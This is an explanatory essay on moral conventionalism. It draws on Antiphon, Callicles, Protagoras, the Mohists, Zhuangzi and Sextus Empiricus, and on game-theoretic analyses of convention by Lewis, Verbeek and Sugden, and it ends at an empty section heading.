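# Moral conventionalism, moral non-conventionalism and moral scepticism

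## What it means to say that morality is conventional

Moral conventionalism is the view that moral standards, or a large class of them, bind people because they are a group's conventions. A convention is, roughly, a rule that people in a group follow largely because others in the group follow it, and a different rule could have done the same job. The usual example is the rule that traffic keeps to the left. Moral non-conventionalists hold that at least the basic moral standards bind people whatever their group's conventions are. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral thought and talk presuppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists the relation between moral facts and human conventions among the field's puzzles.

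Philosophers use the word "conventionalism" for different views, so two conflicting accounts of how much support it has may both be accurate. Open Education Alberta's *Meta-Ethics*, a textbook chapter, uses the word for the view that whatever a society deems right is right for that society. It describes this as the most popular view among people without philosophical training and the one that philosophers reject most firmly. *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?* (Nieswandt 2018) uses the word for a much weaker view, that social practices assign many moral rights and duties and play an important part in justifying them. It describes a large and varied camp of conventionalist philosophers, commonly taken to include Thomas Hobbes, John Rawls and Elizabeth Anscombe, and often David Hume.

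### Three cases

A man walks past a line of people at a bus stop and boards first. Juliet tells Romeo that she will pick him up at five, but at five she is still at home watching a film. A landowner keeps slaves in a country where the law, the neighbours and the clergy all approve. Most readers will think all three act wrongly, but it is less obvious that their acts are wrong for the same kind of reason.

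Jumping the queue seems wrong mainly because it breaks a local rule. Where passengers simply crowd towards the door, the man's walk would break no rule and nobody would have grounds to complain. He may also be acting unfairly, but he can only go out of turn where people take turns. Spitting in public, an example from Open Education Alberta's chapter, is similarly rude because of an unspoken social convention.

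The promise is harder to explain, because it is unclear how a few words can put Juliet under a duty. Nieswandt answers that they can do so only within a practice, a system of social rules, such as promising or property, that assigns rights and duties to those who take part. Outside the practice of promising, the same announcement might create no duty. Thomas Scanlon, whose criticism of conventionalism Nieswandt is answering, thinks that philosophers can explain Juliet's duty by the expectation she has raised in Romeo, without mentioning a practice.

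The convention in the landowner's society permits what he does, so if he acts wrongly, that convention cannot be what makes his act wrong. A conventionalist can reply that the society has other rules which, when people think them through, imply that slavery is wrong, or that the practice of slavery lacks the justification a practice needs to be binding. A conventionalist who can give neither reply must say that the landowner does no wrong.

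### Origin, content and ground

A person who calls morality conventional may be making any of three claims. The origin claim is that moral rules arose as conventions. The content claim is that what moral rules require varies with convention. The ground claim is that moral rules bind people because they are conventions.

The origin claim is a matter for history and anthropology. Suppose that the rule against theft began among farmers who each found it worthwhile to leave the others' stores alone, so long as the others did the same. That would not settle why theft is wrong now, or whether it would be wrong in a place where no such rule had developed. The ground claim also doesn't depend on the origin claim, because a rule could bind as a convention without having begun as one. A king might impose a rule by decree, and his subjects might still follow it centuries after everyone has forgotten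 him, each of them because the rest do.

Traffic rules show how the origin and content claims can both be true while the ground claim is false. Drivers in Britain and France settled by convention on different sides of the road. Yet in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, Monti (2023) explains the driver's duty without grounding it in convention. Everyone has a duty not to put other people's lives at risk, whether or not there are any traffic rules. Where the convention is to drive on the right, driving on the left puts lives at risk, so drivers there have a duty not to do it. The convention affects what the duty requires by changing which driving is dangerous, but the duty gets its force from the danger to other people, which would count against dangerous driving under any convention.

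Monti describes a related pattern in which the link is not causal. Suppose citizens have a reason to honour their president, and everyone understands a certain convention as the formal way to do so. Following the convention is then itself a way of honouring her. In a country with a different ceremony, people would have to do something different, but for the same reason. A non-conventionalist can therefore accept a good deal of moral variety between societies, since much of it may come from applying the same standards in different circumstances.

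The ground claim must be stated carefully, because a convention can help to explain a duty without being its ground. In another of Monti's examples, a friend knows where Joe, a slave, is, and their society has a convention that requires people to return slaves to their owners. The friend has a duty to tell nobody. The convention helps to explain this duty, since it is why people would probably send Joe back. But this is not a conventional duty, because it is not a duty to do what the convention requires. Monti calls it "convention-dependent". A conventional obligation, in Monti's broad sense, is an obligation to do what a convention requires, and it holds in virtue of that convention. This definition is still too broad for the ground claim, since the duty to keep off the left also fits it. Monti therefore adds genuinely conventional obligations, which are more than the local form of a duty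 that people had anyway.

Nieswandt's formula has a similar purpose. If the rules of a practice require a person to do something when a certain fact holds, and the practice has a justification, then when that fact holds, the person must do it because of that fact. For example, Juliet must be at Romeo's door at five because she told him that she would be. The justification of promising, whatever it is, is only a background condition of her duty. Nieswandt compares it to the dollar and the banking system, which must exist before anyone can have a duty to transfer a hundred dollars, but are not the reason a particular person must do so. On this account, saying that a duty binds by convention means that a fact within a practice justifies it, and that this justification does not depend on a general duty to obey good practices.

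Conventionalists and non-conventionalists disagree about the ground claim. A non-conventionalist can consistently accept the other two. But the ground claim can cover all of morality or only part of it. Monti defends genuinely conventional obligations but thinks that, if there are any obligations at all, some are surely natural, in that they do not rest on human conventions. Nieswandt allows that duties of justice might belong to practices while duties of charity do not. Neither position makes all of morality conventional. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the basic standards, on which the force of the others depends, also bind by convention.

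### Accepted and critical morality

The landowner's neighbours approve of slavery, and a visitor may condemn both him and them. Describing this clearly requires two senses of "morality". Accepted morality consists of the moral rules that a society holds and enforces. Critical morality consists of the standards by which one can judge an accepted morality. Philosophers know the distinction mainly from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who revived the nineteenth-century utilitarians' terms "positive" and "critical" morality. Hart drew a similar contrast in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he traced the development of law to both the conventional morality of social groups and enlightened moral criticism.

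Hart used the distinction against Patrick Devlin, an English judge who argued in the 1960s that a society has a prima facie right to enforce its morality, meaning its accepted morality, through the criminal law. According to *The Limits of Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Devlin thought that lawmakers had to find out what people commonly believed about right and wrong, not whether those beliefs were true. A society built around polygamy would therefore have the same right to enforce polygamy as a society built around monogamy has to enforce monogamy. *The Limits of Law* objects that harsher enforcement might have kept apartheid going for longer in South Africa, but it is absurd to think that anyone had a duty to restore it after it fell. This objection applies a critical standard to an accepted morality.

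Devlin had trouble keeping to his own position. He wanted the law to respect liberty and privacy, and he seems never to have asked what should happen if ordinary people cared little for either. The encyclopedia calls this inconsistent, which seems right. The inconsistency shows only that Devlin relied on some critical standards without checking whether his society accepted them, not that any critical standard is sound.

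The distinction between accepted and critical morality does not settle whether morality is conventional. A conventionalist can also have a critical morality, either by using one of a society's conventions to criticise another or by asking, as Nieswandt does, whether a practice is necessary for a good human life. And a rule is not a convention merely because it belongs to an accepted morality. Hart, following Hobbes and Hume, held that no society can last without some rules that restrain violence. If so, every accepted morality will contain such rules, and it is doubtful that quite different rules could have served in their place.

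### Relativism, subjectivism and constructivism

Conventionalism differs from moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some society's or person's standards, though many people hold both views and the textbook chapter treats relativism as the main form of conventionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* imagines someone who believes that people of different castes have different duties simply because the universe is like that. This person is a relativist but does not appeal to human convention. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Wreen 2018) agrees that a relativist may regard morality as objective, though it opposes relativism to universalism and nihilism, while the encyclopedia opposes it to absolutism. One can also be a conventionalist about many duties without being a relativist about what justifies the practices behind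 them. Nieswandt takes this position, holding that a community ought to grant a right that people need in order to live well, whether or not it does so now.

Individual subjectivism replaces the conventionalist's group rule with the speaker's own attitude, so that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". If a woman in the landowner's country detests slavery and calls it wrong, a subjectivist must count her judgment as true, even if no one else there disapproves. Someone who thinks that the prevailing convention settles the matter must count it as false. Conventional facts are more like prices, which one person's change of mind would not normally alter. The encyclopedia's example is a diamond worth $1000, which would be worth more if everyone thought so.

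Constructivists, or at least those closest to conventionalism, also think that agreement makes moral judgments true, but the agreement they have in mind is hypothetical. *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) defends the view that an act is wrong if and only if rational contractors, under suitably idealised conditions, would choose a social order that prohibits such acts. Lying is wrong, for example, if people looking for mutually acceptable terms of social life would choose a rule against it, whether or not any existing society has that rule. Likewise, a society's approval of slavery could not by itself make slavery permissible. The paper criticises philosophers who tie moral truth to the actual consensus behind a community's practices, because this leads them towards relativism.

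Some textbooks, including Open Education Alberta's, also class divine command theory as conventionalist, with God's will in place of a society's. But God's commands are not rules that people follow because others do, and the dispute over human conventions does not concern the theory.

### General and practical standards

Suppose that a non-conventionalist is right about the landowner. Then there is a standard that condemns him although his society does not. This standard would have to be general, meaning that it applies to people whatever the conventions of their society. A general standard can still have exceptions. As the textbook chapter points out, honesty can be a virtue even if it would not be wrong to mislead an SS officer about the Jews hiding in the attic.

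One would also want the standard to be practical, meaning that it settles what to do in particular cases and gives the agent a reason to do it. The rule of the bus queue settles exactly where a newcomer should stand, and it gives a reason to stand there, at least to people who care what the other passengers think of them. However, it is not general, because it does not apply where nobody queues.

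General standards can have the opposite problem, because they may not settle what a particular person must do. Nieswandt's test requires communities to have the practices that a good human life needs. It applies to all communities, but not directly to individuals, and Nieswandt notes that several practices, with slightly different rights, may secure the same good. The test may show that people need some way of binding themselves to one another, but it does not establish that Juliet must be at Romeo's door at five. That obligation depends on her own community's rules of promising and on what she said to him.

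A standard can also settle the case without giving the agent a reason to comply. *Contractarian Constructivism* accepts this possibility, holding that moral requirements apply even to a person whose own aims and interests give no reason to comply, and that whether compliance is rational for that person is a separate issue. Other philosophers think that a requirement which leaves someone without a reason has not yet been shown to have authority over that person.

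Defenders of the collapse argument put these two demands to anyone who rejects convention as the basis of morality. They reason that such a person has given up the only source of standards that tell people what to do, and has nothing both general and practical to replace it. They conclude that the person must end in moral scepticism, the denial of moral truth, moral knowledge, justified moral belief or reasons to be moral.

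## Ancient critics of custom and what they put in its place

Ancient philosophy provides a test of the collapse argument. Thinkers in Greece and China began to question the authority of custom in the fifth century BCE, and some records of what they believed instead have survived.

### Custom and nature in Greece

Herodotus, in A. D. Godley's 1920 translation, tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court how much money they would want for eating their dead fathers. They answered that no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae, Indians who did eat their dead parents, what would persuade them to burn their fathers instead. They cried out and told him not to speak of anything so horrible. Herodotus thinks this shows that every nation considers its own customs the best, and that only a madman would mock them. He ends by quoting the poet Pindar, who said that custom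 is lord of all.

The story shows how firmly people hold to their customs, but not that the customs are right, or that each is right for the people who have it. The Greeks and the Callatiae may have agreed that children should honour dead parents, and differed only about how to do it.

The Greek word for custom in Pindar's line is *nomos*. The usual translation, "law", is too narrow, according to *Justice and Law* (2020), because the word also covers traditions and established practices. The poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BCE, thought that Zeus had laid down the *nomos* for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* explains that the sophists, professional teachers in the fifth century BCE, often used the word for what is merely conventional. They contrasted it with *physis*, or nature, which holds regardless of what people decide or believe.

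Antiphon, who probably wrote in Athens around the 420s BCE, used this contrast to criticise the laws. His tract *On Truth* survives only in fragments, which Ostwald (1990) translates and discusses in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*. Antiphon defines justice as keeping the rules of one's own city. He then argues that a person gets the most out of justice by respecting the laws in front of witnesses and following nature when alone. Laws rest on agreement, so a man who breaks one without the other parties noticing suffers neither shame nor punishment. Going against nature harms him even if nobody notices, as when a man stops eating and starves.

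Antiphon adds that most of what the law counts as just is hostile to nature. His examples include people who fight only when attacked and people who are good to parents who treated them badly. They suffer more pain than they need to, and the law does not compensate them. It does not stop the attacker, and in court the attacker has as good a chance of persuading the jury as the victim.

In another fragment, which does not mention nature, Antiphon argues that two common beliefs about justice cannot both be right. One is that it is just to give truthful evidence, and the other is that it is just to wrong nobody who is not wronging you. A truthful witness may cause the accused to lose his property or his life, although the accused never harmed the witness. This argument treats every harm as a wrong, so someone who thinks that a guilty man has no complaint against an honest witness can reject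 it. But Antiphon is right that a society's accepted rules may conflict, which makes it impossible to obey them all.

Scholars disagree about what Antiphon wanted his readers to do. Some early commentators took him for an anarchist, while Jonathan Barnes found no recommendations in the fragments. Ostwald thinks Antiphon was comparing the advantages of following society with those of following nature, and saw some merit in both. Lea (2025) reads him as arguing that injustice is by nature advantageous to anyone who can commit it undetected. On either of the last two readings, nature provides a standard for what benefits or harms people. This standard is general, since Antiphon thinks Greeks and foreigners have the same nature: they all breathe through their mouths and nostrils, and laugh when they are happy. It can also guide action, but it is a standard of self-interest, so it gives people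 no reason to spare others when they would lose by doing so.

Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, derives a standard of justice from nature. Socrates gets the orator Polus to admit that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Callicles objects that this is true only by convention. By nature, he thinks, suffering wrong is more shameful, because it is worse for the person who suffers it. He says the weak, who are the majority, make the laws for their own benefit and call it unjust to want more than an equal share. They catch the strongest people young, like lion cubs, and tame them by teaching them this. He holds that by nature the better ought to have more than the worse, and he cites as evidence animal behaviour and wars such as the Persian king Xerxes' invasion of Greece.

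Callicles calls this principle a "law of nature". In a note to his translation of *Gorgias* (1925), W. R. M. Lamb points out that the phrase is bold, since Callicles has until then used *nomos* for the man-made rules he despises. Callicles also quotes the poem by Pindar that Herodotus had quoted as a statement about the power of custom, but he takes it to show that Hercules had a natural right to drive off another man's cattle without paying for them.

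The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Callicles' argument in steps. Observing nature can reveal what is naturally just. The place to look is where moral conventions have no hold, among animals and between states. There the strong dominate and exploit the weak, so it is naturally just for them to do so. Many modern readers will reject the first step, because it moves from how things are to how they ought to be. Socrates, who also appeals to nature, instead objects that Callicles has observed it badly, since friendship, order and justice hold the universe together. The Persian invasions were also a poor example, because they failed.

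Socrates has another objection that doesn't depend on any view about the universe. Callicles has said that the stronger and the better are the same people. But the many are stronger than any one man, which is how they restrain him with their laws. So the many are better, and their laws are right by nature. Under those laws equal shares are just, so Callicles' standard supports the convention he wanted to overthrow.

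Callicles answers that by "the better" he means people who are wise and brave in public affairs, and that he never meant physical strength. Socrates asks what such people should have more of. A doctor knows more about food than his companions do, but it would be odd to give him the largest ration, particularly if he is also the weakest of them. Nor should the best weaver wear the biggest coat. Callicles scorns these examples and eventually says that the superior man should let his appetites grow as large as possible and then satisfy them, though this makes what each man is entitled to depend on his tastes.

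Callicles rejects convention, but he is not a sceptic, because he is quite sure that he knows what justice is. He cannot give a consistent account of who the superior are or what they deserve, so his standard is general but settles very little. Most people will also think it worse than the standard it was meant to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Socrates' main refutations concern Callicles' views about virtue and pleasure, and leaves open whether Callicles' attack on conventional justice could be rebuilt without those views.

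### Protagoras's defence of civic norms

The sophist Protagoras saw much more good in shared rules, if Plato's *Protagoras*, in Lamb's translation of 1924, represents his views fairly. He begins with a myth in which the first human beings had fire and the practical crafts but no cities, and wild animals were killing them. They gathered for safety, but they wronged one another so much that they soon scattered and began to die again. Zeus therefore sent Hermes to give them respect and right. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one expert can serve many. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, because cities could not exist if only a few people had them.

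Protagoras thinks people learn to be just rather than being just by nature. As evidence, he points to what they blame each other for. People scold and punish a man for injustice, but they do not scold him for being ugly or small, because they put these down to nature or luck. Protagoras says punishment cannot undo the past, so sensible punishment must aim at preventing further wrongs. People who punish must therefore believe that others can learn to behave better. Nurses and parents start the teaching by telling a child that this is just and that is unjust, and schools continue it with poems about good men. Finally the city makes its young citizens live by its laws, as a writing-master makes a pupil follow the faint lines he has drawn.

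This lets Protagoras reply to Callicles, who complained that society tames its strongest members, that without such training there would be no society for the strong man to dominate and he would face the wild animals alone. It is a weaker answer to Antiphon, who can accept that everyone is better off if most people obey the laws. Antiphon is concerned with the person who could break a law unseen while everyone else goes on obeying.

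In the speech, Protagoras also says that every city needs respect and right, whatever its customs, and that citizens learn what to do from their own city's laws. But he describes those laws as the work of good lawgivers and does not explain how a citizen could recognise a bad law, though a city could train its children just as carefully to keep slaves.

### The Mohists and the benefit of all

The followers of Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the late fifth century BCE, wanted a way to criticise their own society's customs. The upper classes held lavish funerals and mourned for long periods, and many Confucians thought traditional rules of ritual should guide conduct. In the *Mozi*, a collection of writings on the school's ideas, defenders of these funerals ask why gentlemen would follow the practice so faithfully if it were not the way of the wise kings of the past.

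Mozi answers that the gentlemen who defend expensive funerals are confusing custom with what is right, in a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*. He describes a country called Gai Shu, where people cut up and ate every first-born son and called this a duty to his younger brothers. When a grandfather died, they carried his widow away and abandoned her, saying that nobody could live with a ghost's wife. They followed these customs as faithfully as the gentlemen followed theirs. If faithful observance does not make it right to eat a son, it does not make expensive funerals right either.

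The argument is good, but it shows only that being customary is not enough to make the funerals right, not that they are wrong. It also relies on the listener agreeing that the people of Gai Shu acted wrongly. A determined conventionalist could say that their conduct is wrong by Chinese custom and right by their own, but would then have to accept that they did no wrong in eating their children. Herodotus had rather similar evidence but never asked whether the Greeks or the Callatiae were mistaken.

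The Mohists rejected custom as a guide and sought to replace it with *fa*, a model or gauge for judging whether something is correct. Some translators render the word as "law" in later Chinese texts, but Hansen (1994), in *Fa (Standards: Laws) and Meaning Changes in Chinese Philosophy*, argues against assuming that its meaning changed. The Mohists' own examples are tools, such as the L-square a carpenter uses to check a corner and the compass a wheelwright uses to check a circle. Even an unskilled worker does better with these tools than by eye, though his work is not perfect. The Mohists thought that people governing great states needed something similar, and found it absurd that they had less to guide them than a carpenter has.

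The Mohists considered modelling conduct on parents, teachers or rulers. But there are many parents in the world and few of them are good, so copying one's parents would often mean copying bad people. The same goes for teachers and rulers. The Mohists chose Heaven instead, which they regarded as a wise and impartial god who wants everyone to benefit. So they judged a custom or policy by whether it benefits "all under Heaven", and they counted wealth, a large population and social order as benefits. This is an early form of consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right. By this standard, lavish funerals are wrong because they waste resources that society needs.

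The Mohists also had tests for a *yan*, a doctrine meant to guide conduct. The *Mozi* compares arguing about doctrines without fixed standards to telling the time from a sundial on a spinning potter's wheel. The book gives three versions of the tests, with three tests in each, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* counts four different tests in all. Two tests appear in every version. They are whether a doctrine agrees with the teaching and practice of the ancient sage kings, and whether following it would have good consequences for the world. The third test in two versions is whether ordinary people's eyes and ears confirm the doctrine. In the other version, it is whether the doctrine conforms to the will of Heaven and the spirits.

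The Mohists use the tests to reject fatalism, the doctrine that fate decides everything and effort makes no difference. The *Mozi* points out that good kings brought order to the same people whom tyrants had thrown into disorder, so government, not fate, made the difference. It adds that nobody has ever seen fate or heard its voice, and that if people believed in it, officials would neglect their work and farmers would stay at home, leaving the state poor and disorderly. This last argument would not show that fatalism is false, since a harmful belief might be true. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes most of the tests to be about whether a doctrine guides conduct correctly, and a doctrine's effects are relevant to that.

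It is less clear which test is basic. The sage kings matter because they benefited the world and followed Heaven, so the appeal to them depends on something else. Scholars disagree about whether the Mohists thought that acts are right because Heaven wants them or because they benefit people. The Mohists also rejected parents as models because few parents are good, and accepted Heaven because it is generous and impartial, so they must already have had some idea of goodness. This is a difficulty if Heaven is supposed to be the first moral standard, because there would then be no earlier standard by which to choose it.

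### Zhuangzi's doubt

Zhuangzi, a Chinese thinker of the fourth century BCE, raised this kind of difficulty. "Discourse on Making Things Equal", a chapter of the book that bears his name, criticises Confucians and Mohists for each affirming what the other side denies. It then describes two people in a dispute. Winning does not make either of them right. They might ask a third person to decide, but a judge who already agrees with one of them is hardly neutral, and a judge who agrees or disagrees with both is no more help. Any judge must apply some standard, which is what the two were arguing about.

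The chapter applies a similar doubt to benefit. A man who sleeps in a damp place wakes up with a bad back, but an eel does not. A man would be terrified at the top of a tree where a monkey is comfortable. The speaker asks which of these creatures knows the right place to live, and says he cannot sort out right from wrong. His companion asks whether this means he doesn't know benefit from harm, the terms the Mohists used to state their standard.

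The Mohists have a partial reply to Zhuangzi. They assumed that everyone in a society values order, and two people who both want order can argue about how to get it without first settling every question about value. His examples of the eel and the monkey don't affect this reply, since the Mohists were only offering a standard for human beings. But the reply won't satisfy someone who values the rituals for their own sake and would accept some poverty or disorder to keep them. Zhuangzi's argument shows that it may be impossible to persuade such a person from a neutral standpoint, but not that this person and the Mohists are equally right.

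Scholars dispute whether Zhuangzi was a sceptic. He may have doubted that anyone can know what is right, or held that judgments are right from one standpoint and wrong from another. Some readers emphasise his stories about skilled workers, such as the butcher whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he follows the natural gaps in the ox. These stories seem to recommend a way of living, which is hard to reconcile with doubt about everything. Either way, Zhuangzi's doubts did not lead him back to custom. In another story, a friend visits him after his wife's death and finds him singing and drumming on a tub, contrary to how widowers were expected to behave.

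### Sextus Empiricus and life by local custom

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who probably lived in the second or third century CE, went back to custom. His *Outlines of Scepticism* describes the Pyrrhonists, sceptics named after the earlier philosopher Pyrrho. When they met a claim about how things really are, they collected considerations against it until the two sides seemed equally strong. They then suspended judgment, neither believing the claim nor denying it, and found that this made them calm.

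The Pyrrhonists had standard patterns of argument, called modes, for reaching this state. One of the ten modes that Sextus lists uses conflicts between customs, laws and beliefs. In one of his examples, the Tauri, who lived by the Black Sea, had a law requiring them to sacrifice strangers to Artemis, whereas the Greeks forbade killing anyone in a temple. Elsewhere in the book he compares how different peoples treated their dead, much as Herodotus did. The Egyptians embalmed them and kept them above ground, and the Hyrcanians of Persia left them for dogs to eat.

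Sextus argues that a practice seems right to people with one set of customs and wrong to people with another. An observer can report how it seems to each group, but to say what the practice is really like, he would need a standard for preferring one group's view. People also disagree about standards, and a proof that one of them is correct would need a standard for judging proofs, so the observer suspends judgment. Unlike many modern moral sceptics, Sextus does not conclude here that there are no moral truths. Nor does he share Mozi's confidence that a custom such as eating first-born sons is wrong.

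Critics objected that nobody could live as a Pyrrhonist, because a person without beliefs would have no reason to act. Sextus replied that sceptics act on how things appear to them, and he named four guides to everyday life. Nature enables them to perceive and think. Feelings drive them to act, as hunger drives them to eat. They learn the skills of a trade, as Sextus had learned medicine. They also follow inherited laws and customs, and so accept, for everyday purposes, that piety is good and impiety bad.

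In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus considers a harder case, in which a tyrant orders a sceptic to do something unspeakable. The critics argued that the sceptic must either obey or choose to die, and that either choice would reveal a belief about what is better. Sextus answers that the sceptic might choose according to his ancestral laws and customs, without believing that they are correct.

So this kind of scepticism returns to convention in practice. A Pyrrhonist and a conventionalist in the same city might behave identically. The conventionalist believes the city's customs bind him, while the Pyrrhonist has no opinion about that and follows them anyway. He therefore still has a practical guide after giving up every claim to know what is right, but he has no basis for condemning a custom. A Pyrrhonist in the slave-owning landowner's country could live as his neighbours did, and one born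 in Gai Shu might have eaten his first son, unless his feelings held him back.

Custom may also fail to settle what the sceptic should do. Antiphon's witness lives in a city where people approve of truthful evidence and may also disapprove of harming people who have not harmed you. A sceptic called to give evidence there could follow either custom. To find a reason to prefer one, he would have to look beyond custom to the kind of standard on which he has suspended judgment.

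## What a convention is

Antiphon and Sextus wrote about custom in a broad sense that included laws, religious rites and inherited habits. Philosophers today usually mean something narrower by "convention", and most of them start from the analysis in David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis was developing an idea from Hume, who gave the example of two men who row a boat in time without having agreed to. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view. On this account, a group has a convention when its members have settled on one way of solving a recurring coordination problem. A coordination problem is a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do this.

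### The driving game

Two drivers meet on a road with no markings. Each can keep to the left or to the right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each of them. If they choose differently, they block each other's way, which is worth 0 to each. Neither minds which side they use.

Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A driver who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side, so their choices match only half the time and each gets 1/2 on average.

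Each driver has a reason to keep left only if the other will, so they cannot work out which side to choose by thinking harder. Yet people often manage to coordinate. *Conventions and Moral Norms* (Verbeek 2008) describes how the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. A surprisingly large number chose Grand Central Station, apparently because it stood out. Lewis thought that an option can also stand out because people have chosen it before. Once drivers have kept left a few times, they expect one another to do it again, which gives each of them a reason to do so.

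Lewis's final definition concerns a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour, such as keeping left, is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in almost every instance:

1. Almost everyone conforms to it.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
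4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone prefers that one more person conform too.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, about which almost everyone has the same kind of preference: given that almost everyone conformed to that one, they would want one more person to do so.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

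In Britain the first two conditions hold despite the occasional drunk or tourist on the wrong side. The third holds because almost everyone wants to avoid a collision and few people care which side they drive on. A driver who keeps left also wants the other drivers to keep left, as the fourth requires. This goes beyond a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no driver would gain by switching sides alone. The fifth holds because keeping right would suit people just as well if everybody did it. Common knowledge matters because drivers rely on one another's expectations. If a driver thought that the oncoming driver expected her to keep right, she would have less reason to trust him to keep left.

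In *Convention*, a short reply to a critic that has the same title as the book, Lewis (1976) says that drivers' preferences and expectations can be unconscious in an everyday sense, as long as they show when the question comes up. Someone may prefer a cold beer to a poke in the eye without ever having compared the two.

Tyler Burge has a harder case for Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) discusses. The members of an isolated society believe, for religious reasons, that their language is the only possible one. Burge thinks their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with similar effort and it would have served them about as well. If he is right, a convention must have an alternative, but the people who follow it need not know of one. This matters for morality because people often find it hard to imagine that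 their moral rules could have been different.

### In what sense conventions are arbitrary

The fifth condition is Lewis's way of saying that conventions are arbitrary. A rule is arbitrary, in his sense, when it has an alternative that people would also want to follow if everyone else did. Lewis accepted that some conventions are better than their alternatives. English speakers call a cat a "cat" by convention, but Verbeek points out that a name with 26 syllables would be a worse convention.

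In *David Lewis On Convention* (1975), Jamieson asks why it is not a convention to have children by sexual intercourse rather than artificial insemination. Lewis answers that the fifth condition fails. Many people would prefer intercourse even if most others used artificial insemination, so they are not doing it to fit in.

Jamieson objected that nobody knows what people would want in such strange circumstances. Lewis replied that the condition concerns what people now prefer between two imagined situations, which may differ from what they would prefer if one of them came about. For example, before reaching the Sirens, Odysseus preferred to be tied to the mast when he heard their song, although he knew that the song would make him want to be free.

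Seumas Miller doubts that a convention needs an alternative. He uses a game in which two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Miller thinks hunting stag could be a convention. But hunting hares is not a rival convention in Lewis's sense, because a man hunting hares does not care what the other man hunts. If Miller is right, a moral rule could be a convention even if no other rule would do. Burge, however, keeps the requirement that a convention have an alternative, and without it a convention is hard to distinguish from a good joint plan.

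### Conflicts of interest

No driver wants the rule of the road to fail. Moral rules seem to be needed most where people want to break them, because they could gain at someone else's expense. Lewis's third condition rules such cases out, so his analysis may fit languages and roads but not honesty or respect for property. Verbeek replies that conventions can emerge in these cases too. He drops the third condition and works through an example from Hume.

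Two farmers each need help with the harvest. Each gets 2 if they both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. A farmer therefore does better by not helping, whatever his neighbour does. If they face this choice only once, neither will help, and each will get 1 instead of 2.

Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability *p* that the same two farmers will face the choice again. One of them follows tit-for-tat, helping the first time and afterwards copying whatever his neighbour did last. If the neighbour always helps, his expected payoff is 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*). If the neighbour never helps, he gets 3 the first time and 1 each time after that, for an expected payoff of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always helping is worth more when *p* is above 1/2. (Verbeek puts the threshold at 1/3, but his own payoffs give 1/2.) Above 1/2, always helping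 is also worth more than alternately refusing and helping.

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one farmer fails to help by accident, his neighbour refuses the next time, and the two can keep taking turns refusing. Verbeek therefore considers a rule under which a farmer who wrongly refuses help loses his good standing and regains it by helping once, even though his neighbour refuses him that time. When people make occasional mistakes, following this rule is the only best reply to a neighbour who follows it. The rule also has an alternative, since never helping anybody is an equilibrium too. Verbeek concludes that a rule of mutual aid, which most moral codes contain, can be a convention.

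This is a good reply to the charge that conventions cannot exist where people are tempted to cheat. But it changes Lewis's account more than dropping one condition would. Verbeek takes the fourth condition to mean that conforming must be the only best reply to others who conform. Lewis's condition also covers what people want others to do, and a farmer may well want a neighbour who helps whatever he himself does, since he could then take that help every year and give none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf accept that conventions need not solve coordination problems, which in effect gives up the fourth condition.

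### A contest over a resource

Sugden models conventions of property as a contest in which two people want the same thing and each can fight for it or yield. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first person's listed first.

| | Second person fights | Second person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First person fights** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **First person yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both planned to yield, either could get 4 instead of 2 by fighting. If both planned to fight, either could get 0 instead of −1 by yielding. When nothing distinguishes the two people, the only equilibrium is for each to fight with probability 2/3. The average payoff from fighting is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 4, which is 2/3. The average payoff from yielding is 1/3 × 2, which is also 2/3, so neither can gain by changing. On average, both fight in four out of nine meetings.

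A convention can do better by using some difference between the two parties. Under the rule "the possessor keeps it", whoever already has the thing fights for it and the latecomer yields. The possessor gets 4, but would get only 2 by also yielding. The latecomer gets 0, but would get −1 by fighting. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is an equilibrium. Someone who is the possessor half the time gets 2 on average.

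The opposite rule, "the latecomer takes it", is also an equilibrium, with the same expected payoff. The rule "group A always takes it" is an equilibrium too. Whenever members of the two groups meet, the member of A fights and gets 4, and the member of B yields and gets 0. Members of B do worse than they would without a convention, when they could expect 2/3, but any of them who resists alone gets −1.

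The stability of a convention therefore does not show that it is fair, or even that it makes everyone under it better off. People acting together may also be able to change a convention that is stable in this sense. If more than two thirds of group B fought whenever they met someone from A, members of A would do better to yield, and the convention might collapse or reverse.

### Conventions and social norms

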